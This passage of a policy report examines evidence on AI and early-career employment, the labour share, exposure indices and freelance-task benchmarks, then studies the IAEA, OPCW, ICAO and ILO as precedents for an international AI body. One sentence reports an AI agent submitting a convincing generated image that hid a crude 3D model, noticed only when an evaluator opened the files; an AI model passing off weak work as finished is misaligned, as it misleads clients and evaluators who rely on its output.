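Critics have offered other explanations, including the rise in interest rates that began in 2022. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, argue that higher rates affect employment in general but do not explain well why entry-level hiring suffered most. In their August update, the gap between the most and least AI-exposed fifths of occupations is about 18 percentage points after they adjust for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates.

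Education is a more serious problem for the AI explanation. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the gap to about 9 points, and also adjusting for interest rates and remote work cuts it to 8, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Exposed jobs employ many graduates, so the gap may reflect something other than AI that hurt graduates in particular. But AI itself may have hurt graduates because it is good at what universities teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

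*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) tracks workers under 30 in the quarter of occupations whose exposure to AI has risen most as models improved. Between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2026, their numbers fell by about 9 percent on average, and by about 15 percent among those without a bachelor's degree. This is partial evidence that the decline was not caused by a slump that hit only graduates.

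The evidence has other weaknesses. Exposed and less exposed occupations were already diverging during the pandemic, though the gap had closed by late 2022. The effect is also smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records, which overrepresent large firms and exposed jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused.

The Danish study comes closer to testing causation because it separates employers that use AI from those that don't. The null result holds even for daily chatbot users. In workplaces that encourage chatbot use and provide both tools and training, 19 percent of workers say they save more than an hour a day, but most users spend the saved time on other tasks. Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for adopters who changed occupation than for other employed workers, but too few adopters made such a change to affect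 the average.

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) contrasts the American decline with the Danish result as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. The newer Danish paper, by Humlum and Vestergaard, weakens that reading. It finds the same fall in early-career employment in exposed Danish occupations, but firms that adopted chatbots did not drive the fall. Much of the apparent difference between the countries therefore comes from research design.

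Comparing adopters with non-adopters can also miss job losses. Suppose two firms each employ 100 juniors. One adopts AI, cuts its juniors to 90 and takes customers from the other, which then cuts to 90 as well. The comparison shows no effect, although 20 jobs have gone. The same problem arises in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model of automation, where most of the lost sales fall on rivals. But the comparison would look the same if a weak economy had led each firm to cut ten juniors. The Danish result is good evidence that chatbots had not replaced staff by 2024 in the offices that used them, but weaker evidence about the whole labour market or about newer AI agents that can carry out a project with little supervision.

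Freelancers have less protection than employees, so AI's effects may reach them sooner. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of one online platform where writing jobs fell by 2 percent and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2 percent within four months of ChatGPT's release. It also cites a study that found demand for freelance writing and translation dropped sharply while demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24 percent. Companies' explanations for layoffs are less useful as evidence, because some blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

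### Workers' share of national income

American workers received 49.6 percent of gross domestic income as pay and benefits in the third quarter of 2026, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). If the pattern holds, 2026 will be the only year since 1929 in which they received less than half. The economy grew quickly that quarter, at an annual rate of 4.3 percent, Axios reported in November. The government's productivity release that month showed that output per hour outside farming had risen 2.1 percent from a year earlier.

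The labour share is, in effect, a ratio:

$$\text{labour share} = \frac{\text{pay per hour}}{\text{output per hour}}$$

Labor's share of income falls whenever output per hour grows faster than hourly pay, whatever the reason. If output per hour rises by 2.1 percent and hourly pay by 1 percent, a share of 50 percent drops to about 49.5 percent. Workers in this example are better off, but they receive less than half of the gain.

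The decline also began long before generative AI. In a separate official series, which covers businesses outside farming, the labor share was 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest on record (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). This share was 66.2 percent at the end of 1960 and has mostly been between 54 and 57 percent since 2010 (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*), so most of the drop happened before ChatGPT existed. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve dates the start of the fall to 2001 (EconoTimes, 2026, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*). Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks the recent productivity gains predate AI too (Roytburg, 2026, *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*).

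AI can also lower the labour share without replacing workers or cutting their pay. In an economy with an income of 100, for example, workers might receive 50. If a new chip and data-centre industry adds 2 to income and pays 0.5 of that to its staff, workers then receive 50.5 out of 102, or 49.5 percent.

The shortfall in young workers' jobs is too small to explain much of the long decline. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and a little over half of them worked in the more exposed occupations in 2022. A 19 percent shortfall in that group is about 1 percent of all workers. Even if AI caused all of it and none of those workers found other jobs, the lost pay would be at most about half a percent of national income, and probably less because young people earn less than average.

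The small effect of AI today is poor evidence of its later effects. The United Nations panel cites estimates that AI will add less than 1 percent to productivity over a decade, but also a full-automation scenario in which output rises about tenfold. In that scenario, workers' share of income falls from about 60 percent towards zero once machines do more than about 80 percent of tasks. Surveyed experts disagree much more about how labour markets will absorb AI than about how fast the technology will advance.

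### How exposure indices work

An exposure index estimates how much of a job AI could do or speed up. The 2025 index from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency, scores each task in an occupation from 0 to 1 for how far generative AI could automate it, using the judgements of workers, experts and AI models. Occupations that score high on nearly all their tasks, such as data entry, go into the most exposed group. Those with a moderate average and widely varying scores go into a lower group, because people would still have to do part of the work. The ILO estimates that about a quarter of the world's workers are in occupations with some exposure, but only about 3 percent are in the most exposed group.

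Economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) used a different method in a 2024 paper. They measured how closely the abilities each occupation requires overlap with what AI can do, then added a second score for how likely AI is to assist people in the job instead of replacing them. A judge and a telephone salesperson may both be highly exposed, but the judge gets a higher second score because mistakes in court have serious consequences. The IMF counts about 60 percent of jobs in advanced economies as exposed, compared with 26 percent in low-income countries.

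Both organisations derive a country's exposure from its mix of occupations. For example, a rich country might score 50 percent because half its workers have exposed office jobs, while a poor one scores 10 percent. The method can overstate what AI will soon do in the poorer country, where a clerk may have no computer. The IMF therefore scores countries separately on preparedness, which covers digital infrastructure, skills and labour policies, innovation, and regulation.

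Exposure does not translate directly into job losses, partly because demand can grow. Suppose AI halves the time an accounting firm needs for each set of accounts. If lower prices double its orders, it needs as many accountants as before. With the same exposure but only a 20 percent rise in orders, it needs 40 percent fewer.

In the ADP data, total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still grew by about 4 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, compared with about 6 percent across the sample. The indices also score only the tasks that people do now. The United Nations panel notes that roughly 60 percent of American employment in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940. In Denmark, about 17 percent of chatbot users in workplaces that promote AI have already taken on new tasks, such as checking the chatbot's output.

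### Tests on paid work

The Remote Labor Index measures whether AI agents can complete projects that clients paid freelancers to do. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, it contains 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total. These include architectural plans, animation, audio editing, data analysis and web apps. An agent gets the client's brief and files and has up to 24 hours to finish. Human evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's, and the score is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good.

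When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 percent, or 6 of 240 projects. By mid-2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 had scored 15.8 percent, or 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 41.3 percent, or about 99 projects, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about 21 percent in the same comparison, so part of the increase is specific to Fable 5.2.

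The rise matters commercially because, by a rough calculation, trying the agent first now costs less on average than hiring a freelancer straight away. The average project in the index is worth $600, and the evaluators allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. If a client spent $150 on the agent and hired a freelancer only if it failed, the average cost would be about $655 at a success rate of 15.8 percent and about $502 at 41.3 percent. The break-even success rate is 25 percent, which the best agent passed between the summer and November of 2026.

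That calculation leaves out the cost of checking the work, which can be considerable. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that matched human ratings of older models, but it put GPT-5.5's success rate at 17.9 percent, while human judges put it at 6.25 percent. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted a convincing picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude, and an evaluator had to open the project files to notice.

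Longer projects offer freelancers no obvious protection from AI agents. Agents were no less successful at projects that take humans longer, and they failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music. The index is a poorer guide to jobs that depend on physical work or on knowing a client or team for years.

These scores are also more recent than the employment data. The Danish records end ten months before the index existed, and the American payroll figures end in June 2026, before Fable 5.2, so neither study could have detected the effects of an agent that completes two-fifths of such projects.

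### Concentration between countries

According to the United Nations panel, the United States held 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI supercomputers in 2025, China held 15 percent, and all other countries held 10 percent. The United States had roughly 140 times as much of this computing power per person as the countries outside the top two. These shares are based on where the machines are located, which is not always where their owners are. A government may host a large data centre and still have little control over it.

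Computing power does not fully determine who builds models. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13, so China accounted for about a third of the models with 15 percent of the computing power. Some crucial suppliers are outside both countries. The Dutch company ASML dominates production of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC dominates manufacturing of the chips.

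Private companies produced 91 percent of the notable models. UN Geneva (2025) reports that 100 companies, mostly American and Chinese, account for 40 percent of the world's private investment in research and development.

It is much harder to measure whether poorer countries gain or lose from AI. Exposure to AI varies widely within these countries. In Latin America, the most exposed workers are mainly educated city dwellers in formal jobs, so farmers and street traders may see little change either way. A quarter of the world's population is still offline.

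The clearest gains are in public services, and many come from tools built for one purpose. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for an eye disease that diabetes can cause. The screening saved patients from blindness because a care network already existed to treat them. Early-warning systems that trigger cash or food aid before a crisis have improved households' diets across 12 countries. Neither required a country to own a frontier model. But access to a general-purpose model can be dangerous where nobody has adapted it. For example, translation tools have turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides" in Tigrinya, a language spoken in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia.

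None of this evidence shows what has happened to incomes in poorer countries. The United Nations panel warns that economic studies concentrate on rich countries, large firms and formal work. A call-centre worker in Manila could lose a job because a bank in Ohio bought an AI agent, and neither the American payroll data nor the Danish registers would record the loss.

### Agreement, conflict and missing data

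Payroll records, Danish registers and the national accounts are all consistent with AI not yet having put large numbers of people out of work. The American and Danish data also both show that young people in occupations exposed to AI have lost ground. The main conflict in the evidence is between these modest effects and the rapid rise in what AI agents can do.

One explanation is delay, because companies have to reorganise work, train staff and build trust before a capable system changes how many people they need. Another is that tests on self-contained projects overstate what AI can do in an ordinary job. The monthly payroll figures in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) may help to distinguish between these explanations. If delay is the main reason, the gap should keep widening, and effects should eventually appear among older workers or in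 pay. If the gap levels off while agents keep improving, the second explanation becomes more plausible.

A global coordination body could help by collecting data that no organisation now brings together across countries:

| Data | Who has it now | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| AI use by country and occupation | Each developer, for its own products | Whether people outside rich countries use AI to replace work or to assist it |
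| Employers' use of AI, linked to payrolls | A few national projects, such as Denmark's | Whether job losses spread from firms that adopt AI to their rivals |
| Payments to foreign AI suppliers | Suppliers and their customers; trade statistics usually mix them with other computer services | How much of the gain from automation leaves a country |
| What displaced workers earn next | Countries with good tax or social insurance records | How much lost pay new jobs and benefits replace |

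The last row would also provide a number that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's results depend on and that nobody has measured for AI across countries.

Developers hold much of the missing information. The United Nations panel says that national statistics will remain inadequate unless developers give statisticians more access, and that no provider publishes usage figures comparable across platforms. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI policy experts who met in July 2026 generally agreed that they needed more data on how people use AI in practice, but saw structural obstacles to collecting it. Usage data can reveal customers' secrets and a company's commercial position. A developer also has reasons to make its product look useful to investors and harmless to workers, so a statistical body would need the right to check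 reported figures against the company's own records.

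## Case studies of inspection and safety agencies

Governments have set up international agencies to check on nuclear power, chemicals and aviation, three profitable industries whose accidents or misuse can kill people in other countries. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear plants, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical plants, and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits the national regulators that oversee airlines and aircraft makers. All three can impose only weak penalties themselves and rely on other governments to act on a breach.

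### The International Atomic Energy Agency

The IAEA began work in 1957. Its Statute requires it to spread the benefits of atomic energy and to ensure, so far as it can, that its help serves no military purpose. These tasks can conflict because the agency inspects the same governments it encourages to build reactors. But countries without nuclear weapons joined in large part because the agency offered technology and training. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 extended this bargain. Those countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, accepted inspection of all their nuclear material, and kept a right to civil nuclear energy. Western governments consider that right conditional on full compliance, as the UK government's *NPT safeguards agreement with Iran* (2025) states.

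Commercial fears shaped the inspection rules of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty did not require the five recognised nuclear powers to accept inspections, so other industrial countries worried that inspectors would hold back their nuclear industries but not those of their competitors. Ungerer, who represented West Germany in the talks, reports in *Safeguards* (1971) that several of these countries signed the treaty but refused to ratify it until they had seen acceptable rules. Ryukichi Imai of the Japan Atomic Power Company, another participant, argued for dividing the nuclear fuel cycle into blocks, so that inspectors could track material between blocks without disturbing the industrial processes inside them.

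The IAEA's model agreement of 1971 met many of these concerns. It requires the agency to avoid hampering a country's economic and technological development. On routine visits, inspectors may see only agreed "strategic points" and the accounting records. A state can reject an individual inspector, show sensitive designs on its own premises instead of handing them over, and ask for a separate accounting zone around a commercially sensitive process.

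The agreement also caps inspectors' time. For a large plant that handles plutonium, the yearly maximum in person-days is

$$30\sqrt{E}$$

where $E$ is the larger of the plant's inventory and its annual throughput, in kilograms of plutonium. A plant with 400 kg can receive up to 600 person-days of inspection, and one with 1,600 kg up to 1,200. The larger plant has four times as much plutonium but only twice as much inspection. An AI agreement with a similar formula would give inspectors less time per chip in the largest data centres, where the most capable models are likely to be trained.

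Safeguards, the IAEA's term for these checks, begin with a declaration. The state lists all its nuclear material and describes the design of each facility. Plant operators then keep accounts, much as a shop tracks its stock:

$$\text{unaccounted for} = \text{opening stock} + \text{receipts} - \text{shipments} - \text{closing stock}$$

If a plant starts with 500 kg of nuclear material, receives 200 kg and ships 250 kg, it should have 450 kg left. If a count finds 447 kg, 3 kg is unaccounted for. That could be theft or measurement error, so the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reports the figure with its margin of error. At a plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, an error of 1 percent is 80 kg, and the IAEA treats 8 kg as roughly enough for a bomb. Accounting alone can't rule out a diversion at that scale, so inspectors also use seals and cameras.

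Inspectors compare the state's reports with the plant's records and take their own measurements. The IAEA (2025) reported more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 facilities in 2024. If inspectors can't confirm that nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use, the agency's 35-nation Board of Governors can demand urgent action and report the state to the UN Security Council. The Board can also cut off IAEA assistance, but only governments can impose economic sanctions or use force.

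#### Iraq and the wider inspection powers

Iraq evaded international nuclear inspections in the 1980s. At Tuwaitha, its main nuclear research centre, inspectors had access to four locations. They came every April and November, so Iraq could use the inspected buildings for other work between visits. It ran the rest of its weapons programme in places that inspectors never saw. Inspectors uncovered the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War, when a Security Council ceasefire resolution let them go anywhere at any time. An inspector interviewed in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series by the American government laboratory PNNL, called these "dream conditions" and doubted that any country would agree to them unless forced.

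The inspector blamed governments as well as the agency. They had assumed that a country that signed the treaty would obey it, so inspectors checked declared sites and did not look for secret ones. The agreement allowed special inspections elsewhere, but the agency had not used them to search for hidden programmes. Iraq's attempts to buy centrifuge parts had left traces in public sources, and some intelligence services knew about the attempts. According to an IAEA account, the press had speculated for years, but the agency had no hard information. Almost nobody outside Iraq noticed a second enrichment method, which relied mainly on equipment made in Iraq. An AI inspectorate that relied on purchase records could similarly miss a country that had learned to make its own advanced chips.

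In 1997 the Board approved the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives inspectors wider access. They can ask to see places beyond the declared facilities and take environmental samples, which can reveal traces of nuclear material. They usually give 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already inspecting the site, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2021).

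At the end of 2024, 137 of the 188 countries without nuclear weapons had both a full safeguards agreement and the Additional Protocol in force, while 47 had only the agreement, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Brazil opposes making the protocol the standard, according to Hiroshima for Peace. Governments took six years to agree on the protocol as a remedy for the failure in Iraq, and 27 years later about a quarter of these countries still had not adopted it. If an AI body took as long to close a loophole, AI models would be very different by the time it finished.

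#### Iran up to 2026

Inspectors found serious violations in Iran, but their findings did not resolve the dispute over its nuclear programme. After whistleblowers revealed the secret programme in the early 2000s, the IAEA reported Iran to the Security Council, and sanctions followed. Iran later accepted limits and extensive inspections in return for sanctions relief. The United States substantially weakened that deal by leaving it in 2018 and reimposing sanctions (Wasil, 2024, *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*).

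On 12 June 2025, the IAEA Board found Iran in breach for failing to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States followed. In September 2026 the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Reuters' *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Russia and China, which can veto Council action, voted against.

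By November 2026, inspectors still had no access to the bombed sites. The agency's guidelines call for monthly checks of uranium enriched to 60 percent, a short step from weapons grade, but inspectors could not verify a stock of 440.9 kg. The agency did not know the exact location of a newer enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors had been due to visit on the day the bombing began. These details come from the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026). *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the only site inspected in the previous quarter was the undamaged Bushehr power plant.

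Iran says it cannot discuss monitoring while the United States threatens further attacks. It also complained about confidentiality after Washington offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme. The four Western governments that proposed the September resolution accuse Iran of stonewalling. Iran may be using the threats as an excuse, but a country that expects an attack has a reason to hide its sites from anyone who might reveal their location.

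AI could raise the same problem. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* describes a proposal for rival powers to deter each other from seeking dominance in superintelligent AI by threatening to attack each other's AI infrastructure. Such threats would make governments less willing to let inspectors map their data centres, and could undermine an inspection treaty meant to make the rivalry safer.

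### The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons for all its 193 members and exempts no great powers. Iraq's gas attacks in the 1980s had made a ban more urgent, and many armed forces saw little military value in the weapons. The treaty also gave countries a commercial reason to join, because from 2000 members had to stop trading certain chemicals with non-members. The American chemical industry's trade association estimated that its companies could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the United States stayed out. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26, days before it took effect.

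Chemical companies had helped write the rules, advising negotiators for years and letting officials run trial inspections in their plants. Chemical weapons brought them little or no revenue and hurt the industry's reputation, and they preferred one set of rules to a patchwork of export controls. Frontier AI developers, by contrast, sell or hope to sell the models that an inspectorate would worry about most.

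The convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, according to their danger and their ordinary uses. Schedule 1 includes nerve agents, which have almost no civilian use. Schedule 3 includes phosgene, a First World War poison gas that companies now use in large quantities to make plastics. Members declare plants that handle listed chemicals above set amounts, along with many other chemical plants. The OPCW inspects some of these industrial sites each year.

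A system called managed access protects trade secrets during inspections. A pesticide maker with a secret process, for example, can cover control panels, log off computers, remove confidential papers, and insist that inspectors test samples only for the presence or absence of listed chemicals. Inspectors can choose rooms at random instead of seeing every one. If the site withholds something relevant in a challenge inspection, the government must make every reasonable effort to address the inspectors' concern another way.

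Managed access may be the most useful precedent here for a company that fears losing its model or training methods. For example, an AI inspector could run a test inside the developer's own data centre and take away only the result. But a chemist testing for a nerve agent knows which molecule to look for, and AI inspectors have no equally reliable list of dangerous properties. A narrow test that protects the company's secrets could therefore miss a danger.

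The convention also lets any member demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member state, declared or not. The accused state cannot refuse and may get as little as 12 hours' notice before inspectors arrive in the country. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote.

No country has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The accuser might have to reveal what its spies know, and would look foolish if inspectors found nothing. The accused might respond by demanding an inspection of the accuser. A guilty state could also clean up before inspectors enter the site, which can be up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country. The United States has further weakened these inspections with a 1998 law that lets the president refuse one on national security grounds and bars samples from leaving the country.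 Members have generally preferred private consultations. The threat of a challenge may still deter some cheating, but nobody can tell because no member has ever made one. The longer this continues, the more hostile the first request will probably look. An AI treaty could avoid some of these problems by having inspectors visit a few undeclared sites at random every year, so that a visit would not amount to an accusation.

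The convention's main achievement is disarmament. By July 2023 its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. Its response to violations has been much weaker. In 2021 members suspended some of Syria's rights over its use of chemical weapons, but Russia protected Syria from harsher measures in the Security Council, Wasil writes. In 2024 the United States concluded that Russian forces had used chemical weapons against Ukrainian troops, and no official OPCW investigation of Russia followed.

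### The International Civil Aviation Organization

Countries joined ICAO because an airline is of limited use if it cannot land abroad. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, each member accepts other members' certificates for aircraft and crew if they meet ICAO's minimum standards. ICAO's Council can adopt a standard by a two-thirds vote. Any country that doesn't follow the standard must file a "difference", a public notice of how its rules depart from it. The option to file differences helped bring nearly every country into the system, though governments do not always file when they should. Airlines and manufacturers influence the standards through their trade associations, which take part in ICAO's technical work.

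Since 1999, ICAO has audited all its members. Auditors look at a government's aviation laws, its licensing system, how it investigates accidents, and whether it has enough qualified inspectors. They score the country and publish the results. Trade secrets are less of a problem for ICAO than for the IAEA or the OPCW because ICAO does not inspect manufacturers, which share confidential designs only with their national regulators.

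ICAO can publicise a serious safety concern, but the United States can do more damage to a country's airlines. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has assessed foreign regulators against ICAO's standards since 1992. If the FAA downgrades a country, its airlines cannot add routes to the United States, and American airlines can no longer sell seats on those airlines' flights under a shared flight code.

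| Country | Downgraded | Restored |
|---|---|---|
| India | January 2014 | April 2015 |
| Mexico | May 2021 | September 2023 |
| Thailand | December 2015 | April 2025 |

After losing access to the American market, India recruited more inspectors and Mexico changed its aviation law, but Thailand took more than nine years to reform. Losing access can also hurt airline workers who had no part in the regulator's failings. Belfield's certification scheme for chip imports would rely on the same kind of pressure.

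### How the 737 MAX passed certification

The arrangement relies on the regulator in the manufacturer's home country. In 2011 Boeing decided to fit its 737 with new engines to compete with the Airbus A320neo. One selling point was that pilots of older 737s would not need simulator training. Boeing had agreed to give Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the training was required.

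The larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down automatically. During development, engineers gave MCAS much more power over the aircraft, but it still relied on a single sensor at a time. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and respond within about four seconds, although one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the outcome catastrophic. Important FAA staff did not know how powerful the software had become, and the agency agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

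American law allows the FAA to delegate certification work to a manufacturer's employees. At Boeing, a few dozen FAA staff oversaw a certification unit of about 1,500 people. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 percent of the Boeing employees who responded reported undue pressure in this work. A US House committee's 2020 report on the 737 MAX criticised Boeing's concealment and the FAA's oversight. After the aircraft's first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime without a fix. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix.

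Delegation was not the only cause, and air travel had become much safer while regulators relied on delegation. A government agency could hardly employ experts on every part of an airliner. But in this case, employees of a company that was behind a competitor controlled much of the information regulators needed, and the FAA had too few people to notice what was missing. A company that tests its own AI models for a government would have similar control over the evidence.

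A law passed in December 2020 requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information and gives the FAA a say in which company employees do delegated work. It also penalises managers who pressure those employees, and restricts delegation for new kinds of critical features until the FAA has reviewed them. Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors and to act only once per event, and pilots now train for it in a simulator. These reforms dealt mainly with design. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because workers had not refitted its bolts. The FAA then limited Boeing's production. In September 2025, it let Boeing resume issuing safety certificates for some new aircraft every other week.

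ICAO's audits had not caught the problem, because they examine whether a country has a capable regulator and do not repeat its engineering work. Other countries had largely accepted the American certificate. After the second crash, China and the European Union grounded the aircraft before the United States did, and the European regulator carried out its own review before letting it fly again. An AI certification scheme would face the same risk if every country relied on the United States to judge American models. Requiring a second regulator to test the most dangerous models would take more time, but it would give governments a check on the first regulator's work.

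### How far the likeness to AI goes

| Feature | Nuclear energy | Chemicals | Aviation | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countable material | Uranium and plutonium | Listed chemicals, many with civilian uses | Aircraft | Chips, but not copies of a model |
| Visible sites | Reactors; small enrichment plants can be hidden | Thousands of ordinary plants | Airports and factories | The largest data centres |
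| Few suppliers | Few countries enrich uranium | Many | Two main makers of large airliners | Very few for advanced chips |
| Public fear | Hiroshima and Chernobyl | Gas attacks | Every major crash | Widespread worry, no defining disaster |

Chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium. Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, thinks they would be easier to monitor, since chip production depends heavily on two companies, TSMC and ASML. But chips give off no radiation, so a hidden stock is harder to detect, and a thief can copy a finished model without taking any hardware. Better training methods also let developers do the same work with fewer chips, whereas the amount of uranium needed for a bomb has changed far less.

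Brundage expects that inspectors could track the ten largest data centres, but not the largest thousand. Even at a known site, they might not notice that a company had switched off a safety feature that was slowing its research. The nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep the country about a year away from building a bomb, which left time for diplomacy. A dangerous change to an AI system, by contrast, might take hours, though nobody yet knows whether the most dangerous steps would be that quick.

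Critics of the nuclear analogy say it misleads because nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the whole economy, private companies lead its development, and experts disagree about its dangers. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, which reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history, argues that a comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ. In 1946, for example, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control all dangerous nuclear activities. One study in the review argues that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. An AI treaty that froze one country's lead could fail for the same reason.

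This argument is a good defence of studying nuclear history but a weaker defence of copying the IAEA. The critics' objections also apply less to the other two agencies. Private companies make chemicals for use across the economy, yet the OPCW inspects their plants. Aviation is a better guide to the routine work of testing a complex product that keeps changing.

The survival of these agencies proves that governments can agree to let foreign inspectors into private plants and that an industry can remain profitable under inspection, but not that the agencies made the world safer. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. Inspections probably helped, but so did American promises to defend allies, and no one can know how many countries would have nuclear weapons if the IAEA had never existed.

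Studying only existing agencies also leaves out failed attempts to create them. The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 and still has no inspectorate. Negotiators spent years on a plan for one, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly to protect the secrets of its drug and biotechnology companies. The contrast with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has inspectors and had industry support, suggests that such support matters. The comparison is inconclusive, though, because biological weapons are also harder to detect and can be made in a small laboratory.

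These agencies are weakest as precedents where an AI body would have to restrict developers' main source of revenue. The IAEA and the OPCW look for weapons that most companies in their industries do not want to make. Aviation regulators do restrict their industry's main product, but passengers help by avoiding aircraft they believe are unsafe. Companies that buy AI have less reason to stop buying it if the harm falls on other people.

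## Case studies of labour, banking, tax and benefit-sharing bodies

Some global bodies ask companies to give up revenue, which nuclear and chemical inspectors rarely do. These bodies have tried to raise labour standards, make banks safer, tax profits that companies book in low-tax countries, and share seabed mining proceeds or pandemic vaccines. Most have struggled when a powerful country or industry could refuse to take part. The clearest success is the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which left the largest chemical companies with new products to sell and paid poorer countries to switch.

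### The International Labour Organization

The ILO was created in the peace settlement after the First World War, and its founders feared a race to the bottom. The preamble to the *Constitution of the International Labour Organisation* (1919) describes one nation's failure to adopt humane labour conditions as "an obstacle in the way of other nations" that want to improve their own. The ILO therefore writes common standards, called conventions.

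Employers have a formal vote on International Labour Organization conventions. Each country sends four delegates to the annual conference: two from the government, one from employers and one from workers. Delegates vote individually, and a convention needs two-thirds of the votes cast. If everyone votes, employers hold a quarter of the total, so to block a convention they need support from other delegates, such as slightly more than a sixth of the government delegates.

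A convention binds only the countries that ratify it. Unions, employers and other governments can complain that a country is breaking a convention it has ratified, and the ILO can then appoint a commission of inquiry. If the government ignores the commission, Article 33 of the constitution lets the ILO recommend whatever action it thinks wise. It can't impose fines or trade sanctions itself. The ILO used Article 33 against Myanmar in 2000, Belarus in 2023 and Myanmar again in 2025. The ILO's annual conference held a special sitting on Myanmar in June 2026, according to IndustriALL's *Workers’ rights advance at 2026 International Labour Conference* (2026).

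Ratifying ILO conventions probably does little for workers by itself. Peksen and Blanton (2017), in *The impact of ILO conventions on worker rights*, compared countries between 1981 and 2011 and found that those that had ratified core conventions tended to respect workers' rights less. Ratifying may have taken the pressure off governments that had no plans to change. But governments with poor records may also be keener to ratify, in which case the conventions did no harm. Other research links ratification to higher wages and welfare spending.

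Employers can also contest what a convention means long after losing the argument over its text. In 2012 the employers' group challenged the ILO's established view that Convention 87, on freedom of association, protects the right to strike. After eleven years of internal talks failed to settle the dispute, the ILO's Governing Body referred it to the International Court of Justice in 2023 over the employers' objections (Leiden Law Blog, *Right to strike protected by international law*, 2026). In May 2026 the court found, by 10 votes to 4, that the convention does protect the right to strike (Mishra, *Right to strike protected under key labour treaty, says UN World Court*, 2026). Its opinion isn't binding and leaves open how far the right extends. A global AI body that gave developers a seat could face a similar dispute.

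#### The 2026 convention on platform work

On 12 June 2026 the ILO adopted Convention 193, the first binding global treaty on platform work, meaning jobs people get through apps and websites. Between 154 million and 435 million people do such work, according to World Bank estimates in Dawn's *UN labour organisation adopts first treaty to protect gig workers* (2026). They include drivers and couriers, as well as the data labellers and online content moderators mentioned in Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). AI developers rely on data labellers to train their models.

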